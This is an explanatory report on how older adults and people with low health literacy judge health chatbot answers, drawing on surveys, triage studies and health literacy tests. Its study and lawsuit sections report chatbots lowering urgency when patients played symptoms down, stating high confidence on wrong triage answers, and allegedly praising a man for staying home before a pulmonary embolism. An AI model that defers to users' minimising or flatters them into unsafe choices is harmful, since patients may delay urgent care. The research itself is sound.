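# How older adults and people with low health literacy calibrate trust in health chatbots

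## Why age and health literacy matter when people ask chatbots about health

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. These chatbots are general-purpose products, but people also ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines. In a poll from February and March 2026, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

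Health chatbots' answers are often right and sometimes wrong, so users do best when their trust matches how reliable the answers are. Researchers call this match calibration. It is harder for people who can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, so researchers pay particular attention to older adults (usually people 65 and over) and people with low health literacy, who have trouble finding, understanding, judging or using health information. The two groups overlap, but many people belong to only one.

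### How a chat assistant composes an answer

When somebody types a question, the program breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it gives explanations and advice instead of merely continuing a document.

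That loop has no separate step for checking whether a claim is true. When the training text covered a subject thoroughly, the most likely wording is usually true. When coverage was thin, as with a rare combination of drugs, the model still produces a grammatical, well-organised sentence, but it may be false. The assured tone comes from the style of the training text and from the ratings, and it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is right. Developers train assistants to express doubt, and many assistants now search the web first and show links. Both measures help, but the model still writes the summary and can misstate what the linked page says.

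An answer can also be wrong for the person who asked even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a woman asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain but does not mention that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A reply that suits most adults could lead to serious bleeding in her case. Scherenberg (2026) writes in *AI Health Literacy* that incomplete questions can produce general answers, which people may still act on.

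An ordinary web search returns a list of pages. The user can see who published each one (a hospital, a drug company, a forum), often sees a date, and may notice that two of them disagree. A chat assistant merges such material into one reply. In *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a review of 27 studies, Alon and Levkovich (2026) argue that this can compress evaluation and shift attention to clarity, coherence, specificity and apparent confidence. A false answer can have all four of these qualities. Web search doesn't ensure careful evaluation either, since a user can click the first link and stop there. The two are also converging. Scherenberg notes that composed answers now appear in search engine summaries, voice assistants, apps and wearable devices.

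### The four parts of health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, appraise and apply health information. The four verbs come from a model that a European research consortium developed in 2012, and many recent surveys build on it. A man whose doctor has prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, may hear from a neighbour that statins ruin the muscles. He has to find information, perhaps in the leaflet or from a pharmacist, and understand what the leaflet means by a rare side effect. He then has to appraise the neighbour's claim, judging whether it is credible and whether it holds for somebody of his age on his dose. Finally, he has to apply the information, perhaps by carrying on with the tablets or ringing the surgery about an ache.

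The Deutscher Pflegerat (2026), the German nursing council, stresses in a policy paper that health literacy depends on the demands of the situation and on people's living conditions as well as on personal skill. For example, a badly written leaflet makes every reader less health literate.

A chat assistant makes some of these tasks easier. Users can find information by asking a question. To understand the answer, they can request shorter sentences, a translation or an explanation of one word, which Scherenberg thinks may be especially useful to people who struggle with complex material. Users still have to appraise the answer themselves, with fewer clues than a list of named publishers would give.

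Appraising health information was already the part that people found hardest. Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues (2025), in *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty*, analysed interviews with 2,648 adults in Germany from October 2024 to January 2025. Based on the difficulties respondents reported, 72.6% had low health literacy in appraising information, compared with 52.7% in applying it, 46.7% in finding it and 44.9% in understanding it. Fransen, Meulman and colleagues (2026), in *Gezondheidsvaardigheden in Nederland*, surveyed 11,441 people in the Netherlands with a similar questionnaire in the summer of 2025, and appraising information again caused the most trouble. Chat assistants therefore help most with finding and understanding information, which people report as easiest, and least with appraising it.

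### How common low health literacy is

Estimates of how many people have low health literacy depend heavily on the test and the cutoff researchers choose. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of a 2003 US test in which more than 19,000 people aged 16 and over did everyday reading tasks, such as working out from a label when to take a medicine. Overall, 14% scored at the lowest of four levels, Below Basic, and 22% at the next, Basic. Among people aged 65 and over, the shares were 29% and 30%. Everyone in that older group was born before the Second World War, and the youngest would now be about 88.

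Most of the newer surveys use self-report measures, which ask people to rate their own skill, while the 2003 test was a performance measure, which had people carry out tasks. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Health literacy in Korea*, used ten self-rated questions with 5,906 South Korean adults in 2023. *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany* describes a 2024 survey that used a 12-question short form of the 47-question instrument behind the Schaeffer figures. One recent US study did use a performance measure. In *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults*, Yu, Altares and colleagues (2025) gave 2,829 people a short online test in 2022.

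In the table below, "low" means below the level the researchers considered adequate. For the 2003 test, it includes both Below Basic and Basic.

| Country and date | Source | Measure | Low, all adults | Low, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 | Kutner and colleagues | Performance | 36% | 59% |
| United States, 2022 | Yu and colleagues | Performance, online | Over 60% | Highest scores of any age group |
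| South Korea, 2023 | Choi and colleagues | Self-report, 10 questions | 40% | 60% |
| Germany, 2024 | *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany* | Self-report, 12 questions | About 81% | No steady rise with age |
| Germany, 2024–25 | Schaeffer and colleagues | Self-report, 47 questions | 56% | 63% |

The two German surveys took place within about a year of each other but differ by some 25 percentage points, so levels in different rows can't be reliably compared. Comparisons between age groups within one survey are safer, and most show older people at a disadvantage. The gap was 7 points in the German interviews, 20 in South Korea, and 23 in the United States in 2003, where older people were compared with the whole population.

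The 2022 US study by Yu and colleagues found the opposite, and recruitment is a likely reason. Participants came from an online research platform, which 70-year-olds are unlikely to use unless they are comfortable with computers. The result is therefore weak evidence about older Americans in general, though it may better describe those who would use a chat assistant. Recruitment does not fully explain the pattern, however. *Associations of health literacy with socioeconomic position, health risk behavior* reports that in a Danish national survey of 8,455 adults, people aged 25 to 44 rated their own health literacy lower than older respondents rated theirs. A questionnaire cannot show whether younger Danes have less skill or judge themselves more harshly.

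"Sixty-five and over" is also a coarse category. In an earlier German survey, people aged 76 and over had an average health literacy score of 54.4 out of 100, compared with 64.7 for those aged 30 to 45, according to *Health literacy and the role of social support in different age groups*. People between 65 and 75 scored lower than younger groups on finding and understanding information. Difficulty appraising information was not limited to older people, as the youngest adults scored lower on this than everyone between 30 and 75.

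Age makes a clearer difference to eHealth literacy, which is the same set of abilities applied to information online or on a device. Schaeffer and colleagues found that eHealth literacy was low in 71.1% of German adults and in 84.9% of those aged 65 and over.

### Two groups that overlap

Three imaginary users show why older adults and people with low health literacy need separate treatment. A 78-year-old retired nurse asks a chat assistant about a new heart drug. She reads slowly on her phone and has to enlarge the text, but she knows what a drug interaction is and would immediately notice a dose ten times too high. A 35-year-old man who has difficulty reading uses the technology easily, dictating his question in seconds and having the answer read aloud. But if the answer is wrong, he has little to check it against, because that would mean reading a leaflet or a medical website. An 80-year-old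 woman who left school at 12 has trouble both reading small text and checking the answer.

The Korean data separate age from schooling better than most. Among people aged 65 and over, 68% of those with a middle-school education or less lacked adequate health literacy, compared with 40% of those who had finished high school. That 40% matches the national average and is slightly below the 43% among adults under 65 who had gone no further than high school. But even after Choi and colleagues adjusted for education and other differences, adults under 30 had about two and a half times the odds of adequate health literacy of people aged 70 and over. In the 2003 American test, the gap by education was wider than the gap by age. Among adults who had not finished high school, 49% scored Below Basic, compared with 3% of those with a bachelor's degree.

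Many adults under 55 also have low literacy. On an international skills test in 2023, 27% of US adults between 16 and 65 had low English literacy, and about three quarters of those were under 55, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025). The test covers general reading, which is narrower than health literacy, but the limits it describes matter for anyone reading a chatbot's answer. An adult at Level 1, the top of this low band, can find information on a page but can answer only simple, single-step questions. Advice with a condition, such as "unless you have kidney disease", requires more than that. Health literacy itself was low in 13.2% and marginal in 19.3% of 942 middle-aged primary care patients in Chicago, according to HealthDay's *Limited Health Literacy Common in Middle-Aged Primary Care Patients* (2026).

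A finding about older adults therefore doesn't necessarily hold for people with low health literacy, and vice versa. For example, an experiment that recruits only well-educated 70-year-olds includes people like the nurse but not people like the man of 35.

### What changes with age

Ageing weakens some mental abilities more than others. Processing speed, the pace at which a person takes in and responds to information, slows gradually from early adulthood. Working memory, the capacity to keep a few things in mind while using them, also weakens. A reader relies on it to remember the first condition in a paragraph while reading the third. Vocabulary and accumulated knowledge are mostly preserved, and often keep growing into people's sixties. These are averages for healthy ageing, without dementia, and people differ widely.

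Hearing and vision also change with age. Hearing loss usually begins with high-pitched sounds, which carry many consonants, so speech becomes unclear before it sounds quiet. From their forties on, people find it harder to focus on close objects, and later they need more light and contrast to see well.

Some of these changes make a chat assistant's answers harder to follow or judge, while others help. A long answer with several exceptions strains working memory, and small grey text on a phone adds to the effort. Speech is easier on the eyes, but the listener has to remember what was said. Scherenberg describes research in which people understood spoken and written health information about equally well at first, but those who had read it recalled it better later. An older listener with some hearing loss may miss part of the answer and then have to judge the rest from memory. Knowledge helps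 the user. Someone who has managed diabetes for 20 years can recognise a strange recommendation from experience, although some of what they know will be out of date because medical advice changes.

Older people also have more health questions to ask. Long-term illnesses accumulate with age, and each brings its own medicines, tests and appointments. The more illnesses a person has, the less likely advice for an otherwise healthy adult is to fit. The Deutscher Pflegerat points out that chronic disease, and having several long-term conditions at once, are becoming more common as the German population ages. In the United States, older adults must also choose supplementary Medicare cover and prescription drug benefits.

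People who need health information often lack the skills to use it. In Germany, 61.6% of people with several chronic conditions had low health literacy. In the 2003 American test of health literacy, adults of all ages who called their health excellent averaged 262 points out of 500, while those who called it poor averaged 196.

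## What it means to trust a health chatbot the right amount

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a chatbot is dependable, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on what it says. They usually go together, but a man who doubts a chatbot's advice about a rash may follow it anyway because the next free appointment is three weeks away, and a woman who fully believes the advice may do nothing because the pharmacy is shut. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to record what people do with an answer.

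In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, Lee and See write that people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes what they intend to do. People then act on that intention unless something gets in the way, such as lack of time or the effort involved. Trust therefore influences how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. Lee and See give examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

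### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also describe two other properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between systems that perform well and systems that perform badly, so somebody who trusts an excellent chatbot and a poor one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust varies between a system's functions and over time. A user might trust a chatbot to explain a word in a blood test report, but not to decide whether chest tightness can wait until Monday. Trust should also change when circumstances do, such as when the developer replaces the model or the user realises she forgot to mention a medicine.

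This kind of learning is difficult with health questions. A navigation error eventually becomes obvious when the ship ends up in the wrong place, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether the answer was right, because most headaches go away whatever the advice.

To be calibrated, a person's trust in a health chatbot has to match how trustworthy the chatbot is on each kind of question, and so does their reliance on it. Not all researchers use the word "calibration" this way. In a Chinese experiment on chatbot interfaces, it is an index that compares reliance with the intention to verify.

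### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers who know which answers are right can express reliance as rates. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers a user follows, and underreliance is the share of right answers a user rejects. Sensitivity to accuracy is the percentage of right answers the user follows minus the percentage of wrong answers the user follows.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. User A follows 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. User B is warier and follows 60% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. User C follows 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The table includes half answers because its counts are averages over many such sets of 100.

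| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 90 | 85.5 | 54 | 81 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 2 |
| All answers followed, out of 100 | 93.5 | 58.5 | 83 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity to accuracy | 15 points | 15 points | 70 points |

A follows far more answers than B, but they are equally sensitive to accuracy. B avoids 3.5 of the errors that A follows, at the price of rejecting 31.5 more right answers. B has less trust across the board and is no better at telling good answers from bad. (Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them would put B slightly ahead, so it matters which formula a researcher uses.)

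C is much better calibrated, although C's overall rate of following answers, 83%, is closer to A's than to B's. A survey asking how much each person trusts the chatbot would probably rank A first, C second and B last, but those scores wouldn't show that C is the one who catches errors. Comparing each person's overall rate with the chatbot's accuracy would be even more misleading. The chatbot is right 90% of the time, which is closer to A's rate of 93.5% than to C's 83%, so A would look like the best calibrated of the three despite following eight out of ten wrong answers.

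Real people can differ in this way too. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%. A survey of average trust therefore can't measure calibration, which requires a record of what each person did with answers that researchers know to be right or wrong.

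### When almost every answer is right

Now suppose the chatbot improves and gives 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones. User D follows all of them. D's 100% reliance almost equals the chatbot's 98% reliability, and D makes the right choice 98 times. C, with the same habits as before, makes the right choice only about 90 times, because C rejects nearly 10 right answers to avoid 1.6 wrong ones.

D does well by that count, but D's overreliance is 100% and D's sensitivity to accuracy is zero, because D would have followed any answer. Whether this is bad calibration depends on how much harm the errors can do. C's caution is the better policy only if following a wrong answer is, on average, more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With 90 right answers, that threshold was just over one. If both wrong answers concern the best time of day to take a vitamin, D has the better policy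 and C is wasting effort. If one of them says that a heart attack is indigestion, the average harm of following a wrong answer is far above the threshold.

D could do better than either by following answers about vitamins and checking any answer that says it is safe to wait or to change a dose. D can do this without spotting which answers are wrong, but has to know which questions are dangerous to get wrong, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show that.

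### Different questions, different reliability

The best-known demonstration is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT Health handles triage, the decision about how soon somebody needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026, and the team, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, tested it within days. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, covering 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests. The researchers entered each description in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might bias the judgement.

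Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels. Half of the descriptions had a single correct level, and its results on these were very uneven.

| Correct advice | Chatbot agreed | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48% | 52% | – |

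The 52% failure rate that news reports focused on comes from only two of the six emergencies the researchers tested. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about worsening asthma and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about the other four, which were stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The failure rate across all six emergencies was 17%.

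Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Riddle (2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*) that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when time was part of the problem. One asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. A user who tested the chatbot with stroke questions would have seen perfect answers, but those answers would not have shown how it handled asthma.

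Details that a user might think unimportant also changed the advice. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of responses when the message included measurements and in 5% when it described symptoms alone. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13% of responses when the message included a potentially biasing remark and in 3% when it did not. A message describing suicidal thoughts with a method in mind triggered a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 versions with them, a difference that few users of any age or level of health literacy could predict.

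OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and gave a misleading picture of its real-world performance. She had a point about the format, since the prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick a single letter even if it would normally ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that a system that fails with tidy clinical descriptions is unlikely to do better with the incomplete ones patients write. An Oxford University trial with older models partly supports this argument, since its participants often didn't know what to tell the chatbot.

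### What tests of newer models found

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models chose an acceptable triage level 82% of the time, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, 17% of their responses recommended something less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when they kept the patient's words and asked for a single-letter answer.

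None of the free answers told these patients to stay at home. Every answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care, which the scoring system treated as "within 24–48 hours". One physician, who reviewed a sample without knowing the scores, rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. This is only one physician's opinion, whereas three physicians had set the scoring standard using published guidelines. But 28 of the original 33 failures were asthma responses, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether that patient needed emergency care at once. Measuring whether people trust a chatbot the right amount requires an agreed correct answer, which medicine doesn't always have.

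The free answers raise another problem for people with low health literacy, because about 60% gave conditional advice, such as to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was above a certain level. A clinician may consider this safe, but a patient who has no meter, or who struggles with sentences containing "if" and "unless", may take in only the first half of the advice. How often this happens is unknown because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models, not patients.

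OpenAI's objection also depends on chatbots asking for the information they need. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this in *CARE-Bench* with 11 models and cases that revealed a patient's information in stages. The models asked for more information only 19% of the time when that was the right response. A short instruction to be brief, safe and practical raised this to 33.5%, so a user who forgets to mention warfarin still can't count on the chatbot to ask about other medicines. The instruction also reduced the share of urgent situations that GPT-5.5 missed from 15.7% to 9.8%, but the model still treated 16.5% of non-urgent situations as urgent. A limit on answer length may have cut off some good advice, though the researchers flagged only 9% of responses as possibly affected.

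Longer conversations can also make advice worse. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients talked to triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model with medical training. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. The patients then played the symptoms down without adding new medical facts, for example by saying that the bleeding had nearly stopped or that the trip might be wasted. The chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation without further action. People who are frightened of hospitals or don't want to make a fuss often say such things.

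Chatbots are still good at recognising clear emergencies, which even weak models did reliably in *PatientAgentBench* (2026). But the same model would often question one patient thoroughly and act too soon with the next, and a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it handled patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks but only 36% of the triage checks, fewer than a smaller model from the same family.

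OpenAI says its models have improved since the Mount Sinai test. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, was better at recognising when somebody needs urgent care. Physicians rated its answers higher than those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's automatic checks also flagged factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier. These results come from the developer, but they fit the general direction of progress. They also mean that the level of trust a user learned in January may be too low by June. Even if bad answers are less common, that user still can't tell which ones are bad.

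Having a chatbot state how sure it is may not help users decide when to trust it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked for a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots gave a high rating 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency, so a user who followed only the high-confidence answers would not have avoided any of those errors.

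### The Florida lawsuit

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT advice that he says nearly killed him. The details here are his account, which no court has yet tested. Quartz (2026) reports that Winters spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it told him to rest in a recliner and seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this minor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. It also used religious language to praise his decision to stay at home. On 13 July 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Winters says doctors thought his immobility had probably made it worse.

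OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. It added that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone is an oversimplification. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since retired. The *SIM-UT* results suggest that newer models can still defer to users who downplay their symptoms.

Winters is 55, so his case is not evidence about older adults as researchers usually define them. Yarza Navarro-Schär still discusses it in relation to ageing in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, written for the MIT AgeLab. She presents it as a case of overtrust, noting that people around him had urged him to go to hospital. She adds that researchers don't yet know how overtrust and undertrust vary with age.

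If the allegations are true, Winters followed wrong advice, which is overreliance. It is harder to say whether he was insensitive to accuracy. He may have rejected other bad answers over those months, or followed many good ones, and one disaster isn't enough to tell how often he did either. It is also unclear what should have warned him. If each reply built on the same mistaken explanation, the tenth added almost no evidence to the first, even though weeks of consistent replies look like accumulating evidence. The people telling him to go to hospital were a separate and better source of information.

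OpenAI's disclaimer would not have helped much with this. It applies equally to right and wrong answers, so by itself it can turn someone like user A into someone like user B, but not into someone like user C.

### Readings that match how people feel

Older people who use health wearables can check them against their own bodies. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76, all of whom had used a wearable or home monitor for at least four months. Sixteen had no more than primary schooling, but the researchers did not measure health literacy, so the findings are about older adults, not specifically people with low health literacy.

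Before they had much experience, participants judged devices by price, brand and medical appearance. Later they noticed how busy the screen was and how fast the numbers changed. One participant, P2, could not explain the graphs on a device but felt that it must be analysing a lot. With longer use, many compared readings with how they felt. One participant believed a report of bad sleep on days when they felt tired and ignored it on other days. Another found the device more convincing while running than while sitting.

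The runner's trust is far from blind, and it has what Lee and See call functional specificity, since it differs from one use to another. But it may still be badly calibrated, because nobody checked whether the devices were accurate, and feelings are an unreliable standard. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. Someone who feels well and believes only the readings that match how they feel will accept a false reassurance and dismiss a correct warning, even though they had no other way to get that information. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that checking against bodily sensations can reinforce an error when those sensations are delayed or misleading.

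The check is even weaker with a chatbot, because a chatbot works from the user's own description. A blood pressure monitor's reading doesn't depend on what its owner believes, so a match between the reading and the belief is at least some evidence. If a man writes that his chest feels tight but it is probably just stress, and the chatbot replies that stress is the likely cause, the answer will match how he feels partly because he suggested it.

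## What health literacy tests measure

Most health literacy tests measure how well people read and calculate, or how skilled they believe they are. They rarely include false statements for people to catch. User C in the earlier example catches most of a chatbot's wrong answers, while user A follows nearly everything it says, but C may not score higher than A on these tests.

The table below lists the main instruments.

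| Instrument | What people do | Type | Scores that count as low | Covers appraisal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Read 66 medical words aloud | Performance | 0–44 low, 45–60 marginal | No |
| TOFHLA | Fill 50 gaps in medical texts and answer 17 number questions | Performance | 0–59 inadequate, 60–74 marginal (out of 100) | No |
| S-TOFHLA | Fill 36 gaps in seven minutes | Performance | 0–16 inadequate, 17–22 marginal | No |
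| Newest Vital Sign | Answer six questions about an ice cream label | Performance | 0–1 probably limited, 2–3 possibly limited | Only whether the product suits someone with an allergy |
| Single Item Literacy Screener | Say how often they need help with reading | Self-report | "Sometimes" or more often | No |
| HLS-EU-Q47 | Rate the difficulty of 47 tasks | Self-report | 0–25 inadequate, above 25 and up to 33 problematic (out of 50) | Yes, self-rated |
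| Health Literacy Questionnaire | Respond to 44 statements | Self-report | No cut-off, nine separate scores | Yes, self-rated |
| eHEALS | Agree or disagree with eight statements | Self-report | No standard cut-off (range 8–40) | Yes, self-rated |
| Digital Health Literacy Instrument | Rate the difficulty of 21 online tasks | Self-report, plus seven test questions | No standard cut-off | Yes, mostly self-rated |

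### Reading words aloud and filling gaps

In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), a person reads aloud a list of words, from easy ones like "flu" to hard ones like "osteoporosis", while an examiner marks each one. On the form by Davis, Crouch and Long, *Realm Final Test*, a mispronounced word is an error, and the examiner moves on after five seconds on a word. The total score corresponds to an American school grade. According to the form, people who score between 19 and 44 read at the level of a 9- to 12-year-old and can't read prescription bottles.

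REALM tests whether people can pronounce medical words, not whether they understand them. A man can pronounce "jaundice" without knowing that it means yellowing of the skin and eyes. The test is a quick way to find people who will struggle with a leaflet, but it gives little indication of how well the others will understand it.

The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) measures comprehension. Its reading section has three passages, about preparing for an X-ray, patients' rights in a public insurance programme, and consent to surgery. Every fifth to seventh word is missing, and the reader picks the right word from a short list. An item in this style might be "Do not eat or ___ anything after midnight", with the options "drink", "drive", "dress" and "doubt". In the number section, people answer questions about materials such as a prescription label or an appointment slip. For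 example, a question might ask when to take the next tablet if the first was at 7 a.m. and the label says every six hours.

The short form, S-TOFHLA, keeps two of the passages. According to *The Single Item Literacy Screener* (Morris, MacLean and colleagues, 2006), people in its lowest band often misread an appointment slip, and those in the marginal band often have trouble with a health pamphlet. Some researchers add number questions and use a different scale, so two studies can use the same test name but different cut-offs. *Optimizing diabetes self-care in patients with limited health literacy*, a trial of diabetes education, scores the short form out of 100 and counts anything up to 66 as limited.

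A reader has to understand a sentence to fill its gap correctly, but doesn't have to consider whether its advice is good. Someone with a perfect score could fill the gaps just as well in a leaflet that recommends a useless treatment.

### One question from the ice cream label

The Newest Vital Sign tests something closer to what people do with health information at home. An interviewer gives the person a nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and asks six questions about it. This takes two to three minutes, according to *The Newest Vital Sign* (Weiss, 2018), a guide by the test's lead developer.

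In the third question on the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Score Sheet for the Newest Vital Sign*, a doctor has advised a person to eat less saturated fat. The person usually eats 42 grams of it a day, including the amount in one serving of the ice cream. The test-taker must work out how many grams a day would be left without the ice cream.

The British version of the label, in *Development and validation of a measure of health literacy in the UK*, lists 13 grams of fat per serving, "of which saturates" 9 grams. The person has to choose the second figure and notice that the 42 grams of saturated fat in the question already include the ice cream. The only answer that earns the point is 42 − 9 = 33 grams. Someone who uses the total fat figure gets 29, and someone who adds instead of subtracting gets 51.

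If the manufacturer had made a mistake and a serving really contained 15 grams of saturated fat, the true answer would be 27. An answer of 33 would still earn the point, because the question tests only whether a person can use the label. Similarly, a chatbot user who scores six out of six could read a wrong dose in an answer and correctly calculate how many tablets it comes to.

The last two questions of the Newest Vital Sign come closest to testing appraisal. The interviewer asks the person to imagine being allergic to penicillin, peanuts, latex gloves and bee stings, and then asks whether the ice cream is safe to eat and, if not, why. It is unsafe because it contains peanut oil. *Health Literacy among Non-Familial Caregivers of Older Adults*, an Italian study, lists evaluation among the skills that the test measures. That is fair if evaluation means checking information against one's own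 circumstances, as a woman on warfarin has to do when she reads about ibuprofen. However, the label lists the peanut oil, whereas a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen may not mention warfarin. The allergy questions also don't require anyone to doubt what the label says.

Researchers often drop the last two questions. Persoskie, Hennessy and Nelson (2017), in *US Consumers’ Understanding of Nutrition Labels in 2013*, analysed a national postal survey of more than 3,000 adults that had room for only the first four. About 24% of respondents could not work out the calories in the whole tub (four servings of 250, so 1,000), and 41% could not say what percentage of a 2,500-calorie day one serving makes up (10%). People aged 18 to 34 averaged 3.0 correct answers out of four, those aged 65 to 74 averaged 2.5, and those aged 75 and over averaged 2.0. Schooling made a bigger difference, with people who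 had not finished high school averaging 1.4 and college graduates averaging 3.2. Only 54% of the graduates got all four right.

These performance tests overlap but are not interchangeable. *Measuring Nutrition and Food Literacy in Adults*, a review of such instruments, reports correlations of about .6 between the Newest Vital Sign and TOFHLA and .47 between the Newest Vital Sign and REALM. (A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) Some people therefore score in the low health literacy range on one test and the adequate range on another.

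### Do the tests understate what older people can do?

Older people score lower than younger people on some health literacy tests but not on others. *Differential Item Functioning Related to Age in the Reading Subtest*, a study of TOFHLA, describes earlier research in which the same people took two tests. Among adults with diabetes, older people scored lower on S-TOFHLA but not on a short version of REALM. In another comparison, older people scored lower on the Newest Vital Sign but again not on REALM. One likely reason is that the ability to recognise written words, which REALM tests, holds up well with age, unlike working memory.

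Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Cloze Procedure Appropriate to Evaluate Health Literacy in Older Individuals?*, examined why older people score lower on TOFHLA's reading section, which asks people to fill in 50 blanks. They gave it to 167 people under 65 and 69 people aged 65 or over, and compared older and younger people with the same overall ability. The older people were less likely to choose the right word for 11 of the blanks. Performance on these 11 depended partly on working memory among the older participants, but not among the younger ones. After adjustment for education and reading skill, older people scored about 2.5 points lower across all 50 blanks. Without the 11, the difference was 0.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

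That last result is weaker than it looks, because removing the questions that older people find hardest is bound to narrow the difference between age groups. The sample was also small for this kind of analysis. The previous study, which compared people with HIV who were over and under 50, provides more persuasive evidence. Seven of the 11 gaps had also caused trouble there, and the same seven are unlikely to have turned up twice by chance.

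Long chatbot answers strain working memory, as the TOFHLA does. A low TOFHLA score may therefore be a poor measure of an older person's medical knowledge or judgement, but still a reasonable sign that they will find such answers hard to follow.

In the study by Ownby and colleagues, the time limit was no harder on older people. Five of the 69 older participants (7%) ran out of time, as did 14 of the 167 younger ones (8%). People who had not finished high school ran out of time more often than others, so failing to finish was related more to schooling than to age. However, these older volunteers were better educated than the younger ones, and they had 20 minutes to fill 50 gaps, or 24 seconds each. S-TOFHLA allows seven minutes for 36 gaps, or less than 12 seconds each, which might be too fast for a careful 80-year-old who could finish at the slower pace.

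Scores on the Newest Vital Sign depend on correct answers, not speed, so a slow reader can still do well. Older patients take longer to complete it. In *Feasibility of Health Literacy Tools for Older Patients in the Emergency Department*, people aged 55 and over took about three and a half minutes on average, and one took more than nine.

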